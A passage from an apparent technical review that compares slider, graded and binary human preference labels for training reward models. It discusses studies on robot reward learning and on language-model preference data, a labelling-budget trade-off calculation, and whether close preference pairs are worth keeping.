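The clearest direct test of efficiency comes from robotics. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) asked people to compare videos of a robot serving a drink. In one format, participants moved a slider between the two videos. In the baseline format, they chose the first, the second or "about equal". In the team's simulations, this three-way choice did slightly better than a strict binary choice.

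The robot's reward was a weighted sum of eight features, such as speed and the type of drink. The team assumed that the slider position, from −1 to 1, equals the difference in reward between the two options divided by a constant, plus random error. The method learned this constant separately for each person to account for differences in how people use the scale. Reward differences larger than the constant put the slider at one end. A slider position short of the end gives an estimate of the size of the difference, while a binary choice shows only which reward is higher.

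In the first study, 18 people answered ten random questions in each format, plus ten slider questions that an algorithm chose to be as informative as possible. In the second, 14 people answered ten algorithm-chosen questions in each format. Everyone also answered ten random slider questions used only to test the predictions. The sets came in random order.

| Measure | Slider | Three-way choice |
|---|---|---|
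| Log-likelihood of new answers, random questions | −36.2 | −51.2 |
| Log-likelihood of new answers, selected questions | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| Rating of the robot's behaviour (1–5), random questions | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Rating of the robot's behaviour (1–5), selected questions | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of answering (1–5), first study | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Ease of answering (1–5), second study | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The slider clearly improved prediction. With random questions, each new answer was about 4.5 times as probable under the model trained on slider answers. The test answers were also slider positions, which might have favoured that model, but it also predicted better in a smaller check that mixed both formats. Neither difference in the robot's behaviour was statistically significant. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions of either kind were enough for such a simple task. Participants found the slider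 harder to use, and the paper reports no answering times.

Only the simulations show how many questions the slider might save. On a measure where 1 means perfectly learned weights, 10 slider answers reached 0.81 and 20 three-way choices reached 0.79. The simulated users had a random error of 0.1 on the slider, while the value that best fit real people in a pilot study was 0.35. With an error of 0.3, the slider still helped, but it hardly improved predictions of new answers.

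Language-model studies with human grades mostly report accuracy on a fixed dataset. Kaufmann and colleagues found no significant gain from stated preference strength, and their saving of about 30% of pairs came from agreement among four raters. Nvidia's weighted loss gained about a point, and Meta's margins helped less as its dataset grew. None of these results shows how accuracy rises with annotation time under binary and graded labels, so it is unknown how much human work graded labels would save on language tasks.

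### More pairs, more raters or more levels

A developer with a fixed budget can buy labels for more pairs, more raters for each pair or more levels in each answer. A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose the aim is to estimate how often people prefer a certain kind of output, such as one with an example, across many similar pairs. The average share is 0.7, but the share varies from pair to pair with a variance of 0.04. The remaining 0.17 of a binary vote's variance is rater noise. With N votes and k raters per pair, the variance of the estimate is

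(0.04k + 0.17) / N.

Adding raters reduces only the noise in each pair's label, while adding pairs also averages out the differences between pairs. The table compares different ways to use the time that 1,000 binary votes would take. It assumes that choosing a preference level adds 8% to the time per pair, which is the middle of the range that Whitfill and Slocum's labellers estimated for naming a price.

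| Use of the budget | Worth in single binary votes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs, one binary vote each | 1,000 |
| 250 pairs, four binary votes each | about 640 |
| 926 pairs, one ideal five-level answer each | about 3,900 |
| 926 pairs, one five-level answer each, half the raters certain | about 1,500 |

Using more levels looks best here, but only if the ratings are unbiased. If raters shared a bias of 0.1, it would add 0.01 to the squared error, almost 50 times the total squared error of 1,000 binary votes. A developer who needs only the order of outputs could still tolerate a bias towards the middle of the scale.

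*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found that, in machine learning generally, labelling many examples once works better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly when examples are cheap and the workers' quality is above a threshold. If raters are careless, repeated labelling could therefore be the better choice. Even if most pairs get one label, some need labels from more than one rater to measure noise and differences between raters.

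More pairs help only if they add information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. People checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, and software curated the rest.

Asking for a graded preference adds proportionally less time when the outputs take longer to read. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* needed between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. The paper doesn't separate these times by type of label, but if choosing a level takes 5 seconds, it adds 50% to the shortest task and less than 2% to the longest. However, long outputs may also be the hardest to grade consistently.

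### Whether to drop close pairs

The closer people are to evenly split between two outputs, the more votes it takes to identify the more popular one. When 70% of people prefer one output, the majority in a sample of about 20 votes favors it roughly 97.5% of the time. When 55% prefer it, the same reliability takes about 380 votes. Many developers therefore discard pairs when raters report only a small difference.

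*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only "much better" ratings, reducing 673 clear preferences to 291, because participants repeated their "slightly better" choices only 58.6% of the time. But a person who favours one output 70% of the time would repeat a choice 58% of the time. The discarded labels, which the developer had already paid for, could therefore have matched participants' underlying preferences about 70% of the time.

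Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tested close pairs with DPO. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the scores that language models had given the two outputs, and trained on 5,000 pairs from each group. The model trained on large differences performed best, and the one trained on small differences performed worst. This shows that close pairs are less useful for training than clear ones, but not that adding close pairs to clear ones does harm.

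Training then used DPO on the clear pairs, followed by ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred outputs from the 7,387 closest pairs, about 12% of the data. This beat DPO alone on three benchmarks with language models as judges. The proposed explanation is that DPO on two similar outputs can lower the probability of both, while fine-tuning raises the probability of the preferred one.

The second step ignores the rejected output, so it uses the pair as an example of good writing rather than a comparison. If the two outputs are almost equally good, training on the rejected one might have worked nearly as well. A reward model doesn't assign probabilities to texts, so DPO's problem with similar outputs is no direct reason to remove close pairs from its training data. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing less confident labels made their reward model worse.

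*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a labelling budget is better spent on pairs with small predicted reward gaps, which seems to be a reason not to filter those pairs out. The study used simulated labels and assumed that every pair costs the same to judge, though it noted that difficulty varies in practice.

A small gap between the scores a reward model predicts for two outputs may mean only that the model hasn't yet learned which is better. If raters then answer "much better", the label corrects a large error. By contrast, a small difference reported by raters suggests that the outputs are close in quality, so another label would add little. A developer could therefore use predicted gaps to choose which pairs to label, and reported strength to decide how much weight each label gets.
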